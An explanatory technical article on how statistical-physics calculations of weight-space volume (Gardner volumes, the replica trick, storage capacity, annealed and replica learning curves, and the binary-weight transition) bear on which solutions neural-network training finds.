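# What weight-space volume calculations from statistical physics predict about which solutions training finds

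## Background: weights, solutions and volumes

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network responds to its inputs. Training a network means choosing its weights. Usually very many choices fit the training data equally well, but some do much better than others on new inputs. Since the 1980s, statistical physicists have calculated how much of the space of all possible weight settings fits the data, and how that portion divides between settings that handle new inputs well and settings that handle them badly. The approach comes from the study of magnets and gases, whose overall behaviour depends on how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with it.

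### Weights and training

The simplest network is the perceptron. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Larger networks stack many such units (neurons) in layers, usually with a smoother rule for the output. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A setting of all the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight.

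In their 2001 textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck train a perceptron with 20 inputs to tell which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. The perceptron starts with random weights. Its training data are examples picked at random from the roughly one million possible inputs, each labelled with the right answer. It receives them one at a time, and a simple rule adjusts the weights after each wrong answer until it gets every example right. A network's training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. Its generalization error, or test error, is the fraction it gets wrong over all possible inputs, which in practice people estimate on examples held back from training. The untrained perceptron has a test error of 1/2, the same as guessing. After training on a few hundred examples, well under a thousandth of the possible inputs, its test error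 is already small.

Modern networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of the training data, computes the direction in weight space that lowers the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. A solution is a weight setting that fits all the training data, or fits it to within a stated loss.

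### Why many settings fit the same data

Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the ways this happens. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input. A layer of 40 neurons therefore has 40! equivalent orderings, about 8 × 10^47. With ReLU neurons, which pass a positive sum through and output zero otherwise, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also has no effect. Varying that number gives a continuous, unbounded curve of weight settings that all compute the same function. The attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a similar symmetry, in which an invertible matrix transforms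 one set of weights and a matching matrix undoes the change in another.

All the weight settings that a symmetry connects behave alike, so it makes no difference which of them training reaches. The choice matters more between solutions that compute different functions. Training data fix the output only on the inputs they contain, and functions that agree there can disagree everywhere else. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the resulting puzzle. Large networks often reach zero training error, and can do so even on random labels, where there is no rule to learn, yet the same networks do well on new examples when trained on real data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites a more direct demonstration that bad solutions exist and that an optimizer can reach them. In 2017, Wu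 and colleagues used an "attack" data set to push a standard network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%.

### A perceptron with three weights

A perceptron with three weights, each +1 or −1, has only eight possible settings, so it can be worked through completely. The inputs are also triples of +1s and −1s, so there are eight of those too. Each weighted sum adds three odd numbers, so it is never zero and there are no ties.

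Suppose the true rule is the setting (+,+,+), which outputs the majority sign of the three inputs. Physicists use "teacher" for a fixed network that supplies the labels and "student" for the network that learns from them. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, and its prior, the distribution over settings before any data arrive, gives each of the eight settings probability 1/8.

The teacher labels the input (1,1,1) with +. Four settings give the same label: (+,+,+) and the three settings with a single minus sign. The teacher then labels (1,1,−1), again with +. The setting (+,−,+) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 on this input, and (−,+,+) also gives −1, so these two no longer fit. That leaves (+,+,+) and (+,+,−).

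Both settings are solutions, but they disagree on four of the eight possible input combinations. If the first two inputs have the same sign, they outweigh the third, and both settings give the same output. The settings disagree when the first two inputs have opposite signs, because those inputs cancel and one setting outputs the third input while the other outputs its opposite. A student drawn at random from the two solutions has a 1/2 chance of being the teacher itself and is otherwise wrong on half of all input combinations, so its expected test error is 1/4.

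| Labelled inputs so far | Settings left | Volume | Entropy (bits) | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| (1,1,1) | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 3/8 |
| (1,1,1), (1,1,−1) | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| (1,1,1), (1,1,−1), (1,−1,1) | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

If the third input had been (−1,−1,1), both surviving students would have output −, and the example would have eliminated neither. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes learning in perceptrons in general the same way, with examples eliminating the students that misclassify them and the average error of the remaining students falling.

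The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability that the prior assigns to it, which in this case is the number of settings divided by eight. Entropy is the logarithm of a volume or, for discrete weights, of a number of settings, hence 3, 2 and 1 bits. (The logarithm of the volume itself would run 0, −1, −2, with the same differences.) The posterior is the prior restricted to the solutions and scaled up so that it again adds to one:

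p(w | data) = p(w) / V if w fits every example, and 0 otherwise,

where V is the volume of all the solutions together. A softer version, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, set out, multiplies the prior by exp(−loss), so that a poor fit lowers a setting's probability without ruling the setting out.

A typical solution is one random draw from the posterior. Physicists call it a Gibbs student, as do Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*. The crudest way to obtain one is to draw settings from the prior until one fits the data. This takes 1/V draws on average, or four after the first two inputs in the example.

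V is also the probability that a teacher drawn at random from the prior would have produced exactly the observed labels, as Benatti and colleagues explain. A two-way label can therefore lower the entropy by at most one bit on average, and each of the first two inputs in the example lowers it by exactly one bit. It also follows that if the teacher does come from the prior, the teacher and a typical solution have the same distribution given the labels. After two inputs in the example, the teacher was as likely to be (+,+,−) as (+,+,+).

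For larger networks, the useful variable is the load α, which is the number of training examples divided by the number of weights. The example has a load of 2/3 after two inputs. The load is defined as a ratio because solution volumes shrink exponentially with network size. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, writes the volume for N weights as roughly e^(Nφ), where φ is the entropy per weight and depends on the load. Elizabeth Gardner showed how to calculate φ for a perceptron with very many weights.

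### Why volume needs a prior

If the weights can only be ±1, one can count the solutions. The weights of most real networks vary continuously, so a region of solutions contains infinitely many points and one has to measure its volume instead. Ordinary volume can be infinite, as Scherlis and Belrose found for some regions of similar behaviour around trained networks. In one set of digit images, for example, several pixels are never used, so the weights on those pixels can take any value without affecting the measured behaviour. Measuring volume as probability under a prior over the weights avoids this problem, because the total probability is 1 and so every region has a finite volume. A common prior is the distribution that supplies the random starting weights for training, typically a Gaussian. For a perceptron it is often the uniform distribution on a sphere, since multiplying all the weights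 by the same positive number doesn't change any output.

The drawback is that volumes then depend on the choice of prior, as an example with three weights shows. If the weights can take any real values, one weight can be larger in absolute value than the other two combined, and its input alone then decides the output. This adds six single-input functions (copy or reverse one of the three inputs) to the eight majority-type functions from before. The six hold about 65% of the volume under a Gaussian prior, exactly half if each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and none if the weights are ±1. Four functions fit the two labelled inputs from the earlier example: copy the first input, copy the second, and two majority-type functions. The two copy functions make up 71% of the posterior under the Gaussian prior and 57% under the uniform one. The choice of prior may matter less in larger networks.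 Valle Pérez and colleagues tried Gaussian and uniform priors of several widths on a small network and saw very little change in the overall spread of function probabilities.

### Counting functions and measuring weights

In the example with ±1 weights, every setting computes a different function, so counting functions gives the same result as counting settings. With real-valued weights, counting functions gives a different result from measuring their volume. Eight of the fourteen functions, or 57%, are of the majority type, but they occupy only 35% of the volume under the Gaussian prior.

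Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a general result of this kind for perceptrons with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output of 0 or 1. Their result concerns the count of inputs, out of the 2^n possible ones, that receive the output 1. If the weights are drawn from any prior that stays the same when a weight changes sign, every count from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 2^n ways to choose their signs gives a different count. Only the function "always 0" has a count of 0, so its volume is 2^−n. A count of 1 belongs to n different functions, which share a total volume of 2^−n.

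In networks with hidden layers, meaning layers between input and output, the differences in volume become enormous. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output, which can compute nearly all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and recorded the function each computed. Some functions came up many times, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions had equal volume. These functions were simple, in the sense that their tables of outputs compress well. A curve fitted to the frequencies suggests that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws can only show about ten orders directly.

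Picking a function at random and picking a weight setting at random lead to opposite expectations about learning. Suppose this network has the labels for 64 of its 128 inputs. Close to 2^64 functions fit those labels, and together they produce nearly every possible pattern of labels on the other 64 inputs. A function picked at random from among them would get about half of the other labels right on average, and fewer than one in ten thousand would get three quarters right. In this sense, most functions that fit a training set generalize badly, which is the starting point of the online post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. Picking at random from the weight settings that fit the labels, by contrast, favours functions with large volumes, and the function picked can generalize well if the true rule is itself simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their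 network generalized poorly on complicated target functions.

### Two separate claims

Using volume to explain why training succeeds requires two claims. The first is that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. The volume hypothesis, in its narrow sense, is only this claim. It involves the architecture, the prior and the data but not the optimizer, so researchers can test it by drawing weights at random.

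The claim can be false. Benatti and colleagues analysed a perceptron whose output flips back and forth as the weighted sum of its inputs grows. At one flipping frequency, they calculated that a typical solution just below a load of 3.2 is wrong on 49.999% of new inputs, even though it fits every training example and the teacher's own weights are among the solutions. Just above that load, the error drops to 19%.

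The other claim is that SGD ends at a given function with a probability close to that function's share of the posterior. The definition of SGD doesn't guarantee this. SGD starts from one random point and moves downhill, so its chance of reaching a function depends on how many starting points lead there, which need not match the volume the function occupies. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines two probabilities for each function f and training set S. P_B(f|S) is the chance that a random draw from the posterior computes f, and P_SGD(f|S) is the chance that SGD arrives at f. Scherlis and Belrose use "volume hypothesis" for both claims together, and they think the strictest form of the second, that training samples exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks.

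Either claim can hold without the other. If most of the volume generalizes well but SGD mostly finds solutions that occupy little of it, a volume calculation describes networks that training rarely produces. If SGD samples solutions in proportion to their volume but most of the volume generalizes poorly, trained networks should do badly on new inputs, as the calculation would predict. A trained network's low test error does not establish either claim by itself, because SGD may have reached a good solution that is rare in the posterior.

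## Gardner's calculation: how much of weight space fits random data

In papers from 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner calculated how much of a perceptron's weight space fits a set of examples labeled by coin flips. These labels follow no rule, so the calculation measures storage, or how many arbitrary input-label pairs a given number of weights can hold. Malatesta explains the method in modern notation. Physicists use the same steps when a teacher supplies the labels.

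### The volume as an integral

The perceptron has N weights, which together form a point w on a sphere of radius √N, so the average squared weight is 1. The prior is uniform on the sphere. There are P = αN examples. Each input ξ consists of N independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The perceptron gets the example right if the quantity

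Δ = y (w · ξ) / √N,

called the stability of the example, is positive. Dividing by √N keeps Δ at around 1 in size however many weights there are. A stricter requirement is Δ ≥ κ, where κ is a number called the margin. The larger the margin, the more noise an input can take before the perceptron's output flips.

The Gardner volume is

Z = ∫ dμ(w) Θ(Δ₁ − κ) Θ(Δ₂ − κ) ⋯ Θ(Δ_P − κ),

where dμ(w) stands for the prior and Θ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The product equals 1 if w satisfies every example and 0 if it fails even one, so the integral is the volume of the solutions.

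When κ = 0, each example rules out the half of the sphere where its stability is negative. The weights that remain after P examples form the intersection of P half-spheres, which is convex and therefore connected. The remaining set is also convex when the margin κ is positive. A negative margin tolerates small errors, so each example removes less than half of the sphere, and the remaining set can be non-convex or disconnected.

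### Average volume and typical volume

The volume Z depends on which examples are drawn, so it is random. Any fixed w gets a coin-flip label right with probability 1/2, so at zero margin the average of Z is exactly 2^−P.

The average can be far from the value for a typical data set. In the earlier example with three ±1 weights, two settings remained after the first two inputs, and both gave the same output on (−1,−1,1). Choosing the label for that input by coin flip therefore either keeps both settings or eliminates both. The average number left is one, but the actual number is always two or zero.

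The gap between the average and typical volumes grows with the number of examples. Suppose each example keeps either 90% or 10% of the remaining volume, with equal probability. After 100 examples, the average volume is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. A typical sequence has about fifty factors of each kind, which gives a volume of about 0.3^100, or 5 × 10^−53. Nearly all of the average comes from rare sequences with unusually many 90% factors.

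Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the sum divided by N settles down to the same value for nearly every data set. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm to get the entropy per weight:

φ = lim (1/N) ⟨ln Z⟩ as N → ∞,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over data sets. Physicists call this a quenched average and call the logarithm of the average volume, ln⟨Z⟩, an annealed one. The annealed value is never below the quenched one, so it gives an upper bound. For the sphere at zero margin the bound is φ ≤ −α ln 2. Since −α ln 2 is finite at every load, the annealed calculation gives no sign that the solutions ever run out.

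### The replica trick

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica trick replaces it with averages of powers, using the fact that Zⁿ = exp(n ln Z) is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small:

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0.

For a single factor that is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the right-hand side is −0.5 at n = 1, −1.08 at n = 0.1 and −1.19 at n = 0.01. As n goes to zero, it approaches −1.20, the logarithm of 0.3, which is the correct typical value. In Gardner's problem, nobody knows how to average Zⁿ directly for fractional n. Physicists instead find a formula for whole numbers n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then let n go to zero in it. This last step has no general justification, which is the main reason mathematicians spent decades looking for other proofs.

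For whole n, Zⁿ is the volume of groups of n weight settings that all fit the same examples. Physicists call the members of a group replicas. The advantage of working with groups is that the average over inputs becomes simple. For any one example, the n stabilities are Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the correlation between replicas a and b is their overlap,

q_ab = (w_a · w_b) / N.

The overlap is 1 for identical weight settings, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaging over the inputs leaves an expression that depends on the replicas only through their overlaps.

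With two replicas and zero margin, the chance that both fit a given example is 1/4 + arcsin(q)/2π. This is 1/4 if the replicas are perpendicular and 1/2 if they are identical. High overlap makes a joint fit more likely, but few pairs on a high-dimensional sphere have a high overlap. The share of pairs with overlap near q is roughly (1 − q²)^(N/2). Multiplying the two effects gives

(1 − q²)^(N/2) × (1/4 + arcsin(q)/2π)^(αN).

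Both factors are exponential in N, so for large N a single value of q dominates the total. The same holds for larger groups, with one overlap for every pair.

Finishing the calculation requires a guess about the pattern of overlaps. Gardner made the simplest guess, that every pair has the same overlap q, which is known as replica symmetry. Under this assumption, q is the overlap between two solutions drawn independently from the posterior for the same data set.

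### The entropy formula

Letting n go to zero gives the replica-symmetric entropy. With the constant for the whole sphere removed, so that a volume of 1 has entropy 0, Malatesta's result simplifies to

φ = ½ ln(1 − q) + q / (2(1 − q)) + α ∫ Dx ln H(u), with u = (κ + √q x) / √(1 − q).

Here ∫ Dx means an average over a standard Gaussian variable x, and H(u) is the probability that another standard Gaussian variable exceeds u.

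The terms without α depend only on the geometry of the sphere, and physicists call them the entropic part. Without data, q is 0 and they vanish. The remaining term, the energetic part, describes the effect of adding one example. Typical solutions share part of their response to a new example, and this shared part is √q x. The rest of the response varies between solutions, with variance 1 − q. H(u) is the fraction of current solutions that also fit the new example, and the average of ln H(u) is the resulting change in entropy.

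The value of q is the one at which φ stops changing as q varies. Because n has gone to zero, this is the lowest point of the curve and not the highest. (A group of n replicas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is negative for n between 0 and 1.) Setting the slope to zero gives

q = α (1 − q) ∫ Dx [G(u)/H(u)]²,

where G is the standard Gaussian density. One case at zero margin is partly solvable by hand. If q = 1/2, then u is simply x, H(x) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is exactly −1. The entropy is therefore 0.153 − α. The equation for q puts this case at a load of 0.84, so φ is −0.69. Numerical integration gives other points on the same curve:

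| Load α | Overlap q | Typical entropy φ | Annealed value −α ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.2 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.58 |
| 1.45 | 0.8 | −1.49 | −1.00 |
| 1.70 | 0.9 | −2.08 | −1.18 |
| 2 | 1 | −∞ | −1.39 |

The annealed value is a good approximation at low loads but becomes too high as the load grows. With 1,000 weights at a load of 0.84, the average volume is about 10^45 times the typical one. As the load approaches 2, the overlap between solutions rises to 1 and the entropy falls without limit. The remaining solutions concentrate around a single direction on the sphere until none are left.

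### Storage capacity

The load at which the solutions disappear is the storage capacity, α_c. To find it for any margin of zero or more, let q go to 1 in the equation for q. The factor 1 − q tends to zero while the integral grows, and their product has a finite limit, so that

α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫ Dt (t + κ)², with t running from −κ to infinity.

By symmetry, the integral is the average of max(κ − z, 0)², where z is a standard Gaussian variable. *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) evaluates it as (κ² + 1)Φ(κ) + κG(κ), where Φ(κ) is the probability that z is below κ.

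At zero margin the integral is half the Gaussian's variance of 1, so the capacity is 2, meaning a perceptron can store two random labels per weight. At κ = 1 the integral is 2 × 0.8413 + 0.2420 = 1.925, so the capacity is about 0.52, nearly three quarters lower than at zero margin.

The zero-margin value has an independent check that needs no replicas. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2^P possible labellings of P inputs a perceptron with N weights can produce. If the inputs are in general position, the count is

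2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + ⋯ + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At P = 2N this is exactly half of all labellings. Three weights, for instance, can produce 32 of the 64 labellings of six inputs. The change around P = 2N is gradual for small networks and abrupt for large ones. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can produce almost every labelling of 1,800 inputs but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 inputs. Cover's count agrees with Gardner's result on where solutions stop existing, but it gives no information on how much volume they occupy before that point, or on positive margins.

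### Weights of ±1

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the integral over the sphere becomes a sum over 2^N settings. Physicists call this version the binary or Ising perceptron. The average number of solutions at zero margin is 2^N × 2^−P = 2^(N(1−α)). When the load α exceeds 1, this average goes to zero as N grows, and since the number of solutions is a whole number, almost every data set has none. The capacity is therefore at most 1, or one stored label per one-bit weight.

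In Gardner's calculation the energetic part stays the same. The entropic part becomes

∫ Dx ln(2 cosh(√r x)) − r(1 − q)/2,

where r is an extra parameter that one solves for together with q. The rule that worked on the sphere, which looks for the load at which q reaches 1, now gives the wrong answer. Nakajima proved that at zero margin the two equations have exactly one solution up to a load of 4/π, about 1.27, and none from there on. As the load approaches 4/π, q tends to 1 and the formula's entropy tends to −∞. But 1.27 is above the upper bound of 1, so it cannot be the capacity.

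The error appears earlier in the curve, at a load of about 0.833, where the replica-symmetric entropy crosses zero. For ±1 weights the entropy is the logarithm of the number of weight settings that fit the data, so it cannot be negative while any solution exists, and the curve is meaningless beyond that point. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard redid the calculation without requiring all pairs of replicas to have the same overlap. They used one-step replica symmetry breaking, which sorts the replicas into groups, with one overlap for pairs in the same group and another for pairs in different groups. They found that the capacity is the load at which the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero. At that load q is only about 0.56, so the last binary solutions are still far apart.

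Solutions exist below capacity, but they can be hard to find. *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) reports that the best available algorithms for binary weights stop working at loads of about 0.75 to 0.77.

### Which predictions mathematicians have proved

Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for the sphere in 2003, for every margin of zero or more (reported in Chen and Mourrat, 2026, *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*). Their proof doesn't use replicas, but it requires the solution set to be convex, a condition that fails for negative margins and for ±1 weights.

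Proofs for binary weights took much longer. The usual way to prove that solutions exist is to show that their number stays close to its average. This fails for binary weights because the typical number of solutions should be exponentially smaller than the average at every load, according to *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026). Even a small improvement on the capacity's upper bound of 1 was difficult. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche in 1998 and Michel Talagrand in 1999 independently brought it below 0.996, according to *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024), which lowered it to 0.847. Talagrand also proved the replica-symmetric entropy formula at small loads. *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities* (Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, 2022) gave another proof that covers a wider class of constraints.

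Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved in 2019 that the capacity at zero margin is at least the Krauth-Mézard value, provided that a certain function of one variable is negative over the required range. Huang proved the matching upper bound in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (2024), under a similar condition on a function of two variables. Both proofs handle the large gap between the typical and average number of solutions by fixing an estimate of the solution set's centre before averaging.

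In *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, Shmalo (2026) verified both conditions by computer. The programs used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, and checked the inequalities on thousands of small regions that together cover all cases. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. The capacity therefore lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both ±1 and Gaussian inputs. This proves the zero-margin case of the prediction Krauth and Mézard made 37 years earlier.

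Proving the capacity does not prove the entropy formula at every load below it. Later in 2026, OpenAI proved formulas for both the spherical and the binary perceptron that hold at every load, as Chen and Mourrat report. The formulas give the free energy, a version of the entropy in which weight settings that violate an example are penalized rather than excluded. They do not assume replica symmetry, because they allow the overlap between two replicas to take a range of values. OpenAI's main theorem for binary weights applies only to bounded penalties. Requiring the weights to fit every example amounts to an infinite penalty, so the theorem does not directly count exact solutions. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) arrives at the same formula differently, by building up the system one weight or one example at a time.

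### Networks with a hidden layer

The simplest extension is the committee machine, in which several perceptrons each vote + or − and the majority decides the output. The volume is again an integral with one constraint per example, but there are now several ways to satisfy each one. With three hidden perceptrons, four of the eight possible vote patterns produce any given label, so P examples allow 4^P combinations of votes. Each combination fixes the labels that each hidden perceptron must produce, and the weights that produce them form a convex set. The full solution set is the union of these convex sets and is generally not convex itself.

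A single number q also no longer describes the overlap between two solutions. They may divide the task differently among their hidden perceptrons, and swapping two hidden perceptrons leaves the output unchanged, so the calculation has to track the overlap between each hidden perceptron of one solution and each hidden perceptron of the other. Without convexity, replica symmetry can fail, as it does for binary weights, and the argument that settled the spherical perceptron no longer applies. Franchini and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to committee machines and deeper networks, but they do not carry out the extension.

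### Storage and generalization

Malatesta points out that the storage problem has no generalization error. If the new inputs also have random labels, every solution gets half of them wrong, whatever its volume. So Gardner's result gives the total volume of the solutions, but not separate volumes for those that generalize well and those that generalize badly.

Random labels also shrink the volume of solutions faster than labels from a rule do. If 90% of the current solutions would answer + on a new input, a coin-flip label is equally likely to match the 90% or the 10%, and it lowers the entropy by 1.74 bits on average. A label from a teacher drawn from the same prior matches the 90% nine times out of ten, and the average loss is 0.47 bits. The average loss per example is at least one bit for random labels and at most one bit for a teacher of this kind. At a load of 0.84, the spherical perceptron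 has lost about 1.18 bits per random label. With a teacher of the same architecture, there is also no limit on how many examples can be stored, since the teacher's own weights always fit.

A high overlap between solutions is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a rule. Just below a load of 2, nearly all solutions to the storage problem give the same output on almost every new input, even though the training data is random and contains no rule to learn.

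## From solution volume to test error

When a teacher labels the examples, solutions can differ in test error, which is how often they disagree with the teacher on new inputs. The volume calculation can group weight settings by test error and give the volume in each group that still fits the examples as more are added. The simplest version needs only the prior volume at each test error and the fraction of it that each example removes.

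### The annealed learning curve

For a perceptron the first ingredient is pure geometry. Student and teacher each cut the input space in two along a plane, and they disagree on the inputs that fall between the planes. If the angle between their weight vectors is θ, that is a fraction θ/π of all inputs, so the test error is e = θ/π. On the N-dimensional sphere, the weight settings at angle θ from the teacher form a smaller sphere, whose size is proportional to (sin θ)^(N−2). For large N, the prior volume at test error e is therefore about exp(N s(e)), with

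s(e) = ln sin(πe).

This is zero at e = 1/2 and negative everywhere else. With 1,000 weights, the volume at a test error of 40% is about 10^−22 of the total, so before training practically every student has a test error close to 50%.

A student with test error e gets each random example right with probability 1 − e, and survives αN of them with probability (1 − e)^(αN). The average volume of solutions at test error e is then

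exp(N [s(e) + α ln(1 − e)]).

Physicists call the first term the entropy and the second the energy. The entropy favours the students that are common, and the energy favours those that are accurate. Because N multiplies the whole bracket, nearly all the volume sits where the bracket is largest. At a load of 5 the values are:

| Test error e | s(e) | 5 ln(1 − e) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.17 | −0.53 | −1.70 |
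| 0.155 | −0.76 | −0.84 | −1.60 |
| 0.20 | −0.53 | −1.12 | −1.65 |
| 0.40 | −0.05 | −2.55 | −2.60 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −3.47 | −3.47 |

The peak is at about 0.155. The neighbouring rows look close, but with 1,000 weights a difference of 0.1 in the sum is a factor of e^100 in volume. Students with a test error of 10% do fit the data, and there are just far fewer of them. In general the peak satisfies

π cot(πe) = α / (1 − e).

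When e is small, the left side is close to 1/e, so at large loads the test error is about 1/α.

The argument is not specific to perceptrons. Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) showed in *Exhaustive Learning* that the learning curve depends only on the prior distribution of test error, which is fixed before training. Each training example multiplies the density at test error e by 1 − e, and the expected error after P examples is the mean of the resulting distribution, once normalized.

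The perceptron with three ±1 weights from the background section provides a check on the formula. One of its eight settings is the teacher, six have a test error of 1/2, and one, the teacher's opposite, is always wrong. After P random examples, the average number of settings that fit all of them is 1 + 6/2^P, which gives an expected error of 3/8 after one example, 0.30 after two and 0.21 after three. Averaging over every possible sequence of inputs gives exact values of 3/8, 0.28 and 0.16, so the formula is correct after one example but overestimates the error after two and three.

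In the same period, Esther Levin, Naftali Tishby and Sara Solla developed a version for smooth losses, in which a poor fit lowers the weight given to a parameter setting without excluding it. In *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory* (1992), Bilbro and Van den Bout derived the same theory without statistical mechanics and argued that it applies to any problem of modelling data.

### Exact errors for a random solution and for a vote

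The calculation above is pessimistic because it averages the volume and not its logarithm. As with random labels, unusual data sets dominate that average, and here they are the ones that happen to spare inaccurate students. Gardner's replica method removes the bias. Since a teacher drawn from the prior is distributed like a typical solution, its overlap with a student equals q, the overlap between two students. The equation for q becomes

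q = 2α ∫ Dx G(u)² / H(u), with u = √q x / √(1 − q),

and the test error of a typical solution is arccos(q)/π. At a load of 5, q is 0.93 and the error is 0.118, about a quarter below the annealed value.

A learner with access to all the solutions can do better by taking their majority vote on each new input. This vote is the Bayes-optimal prediction, meaning that no other method has a lower expected error when the teacher comes from the prior. For a large perceptron, the vote gives the same answers as a single perceptron whose weights are the average of all the solutions. Averaging cancels the directions in which the solutions differ and keeps what they share, so the average makes a smaller angle with the teacher. The cosine of that angle is √q instead of q, which gives an error of arccos(√q)/π.

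| Load α | Annealed estimate | Random solution | Vote over all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.118 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| large | 1/α | 0.625/α | 0.44/α |

At large loads the two exact errors differ by a factor of √2. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) reports the same limiting factor for a perceptron that learns from noisy labels. The set of solutions is convex, so their average, rescaled to the right length, is also a solution. At a load of 5, some weight setting therefore fits the data and has a test error of 0.084, but a random draw from the posterior would almost never produce it.

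All three curves fall only as 1/α, because an example is informative only if the surviving solutions disagree about it, and such examples become rare. The number-ranking perceptron of Engel and Van den Broeck illustrates this. Correct weights on the three leading digits of each number are enough to classify 15/16 of all inputs correctly, and training settles those weights first. The last digits matter only when all the earlier ones are equal, so few examples provide information about their weights.

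In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) compared the annealed approximation with the replica theory. They found that it works well for rules that some setting of the student's weights computes exactly, but generally gets the shape of the learning curve wrong for rules that no setting computes. They also treated a limit in which the posterior penalizes training errors only weakly and the number of examples grows to compensate. The approximation becomes exact in this limit because the peculiarities of individual data sets average out. Few people would want to train a network this way, but the limit makes new architectures much easier to analyse.

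### The jump with binary weights

With weights of ±1 the same competition ends differently. A student that differs from the teacher in a fraction f of its weights has an overlap of 1 − 2f with it, which corresponds to f = sin²(πe/2). The logarithm of the number of such students, per weight, is

s(e) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f).

This entropy is zero at e = 0, where the only student is the teacher itself. Near zero it grows roughly as e² ln(1/e), more slowly than the energy term αe. The examples therefore eliminate the teacher's closest neighbours first, relative to how many of them there are. With 1,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight has a test error of 2%. Its chance of fitting 1,245 examples is about one in 10^11, and there are only a thousand such students. On the sphere, students can be arbitrarily close to the teacher, so the error can shrink smoothly.

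Haussler, Kearns and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. They group the students into shells of equal test error and add up the expected number in each shell that fit the data. If s(e) + α ln(1 − e) is negative at some error, the expected number there goes to zero as N grows, and so does the chance that any student there fits the data. At a load of 1.2, this confines all solutions other than the teacher to test errors between roughly 0.12 and 0.43. Above 1.448, the sum is negative at every error except zero, and the teacher is the only solution. The result covers the worst solution as well as the typical one, so it holds for every algorithm that fits the data. Older bounds based only on the number of functions would require a number of examples proportional to N^1.5, while under this one a number proportional to N is enough.

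The true transition comes earlier, at a load of 1.245 according to Géza Györgyi's 1990 replica analysis. Haussler and colleagues note that exhaustive computer enumeration for up to 32 weights is consistent with that value. No method can identify the teacher below a load of 1, because each label carries at most one bit and the teacher has N unknown bits. In the equations, a typical solution's test error drops from about 0.26 to zero at the transition. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, contrast this discontinuity with the gradual decline they found for continuous weights.

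Above a load of 1.245, the replica equations still have a second solution, in which the student has not found the teacher. As the load increases, the test error of this solution falls from 0.26 to about 0.15, until the solution disappears at 1.49. Its entropy is negative, so no weight setting in that region fits all the examples, but many fit nearly all of them. A student that explores weight space in small steps, mostly keeping changes that improve its fit, can get stuck there, because reaching the teacher would require crossing a range of test errors where almost no weight settings fit well. Physicists call such a state metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point.

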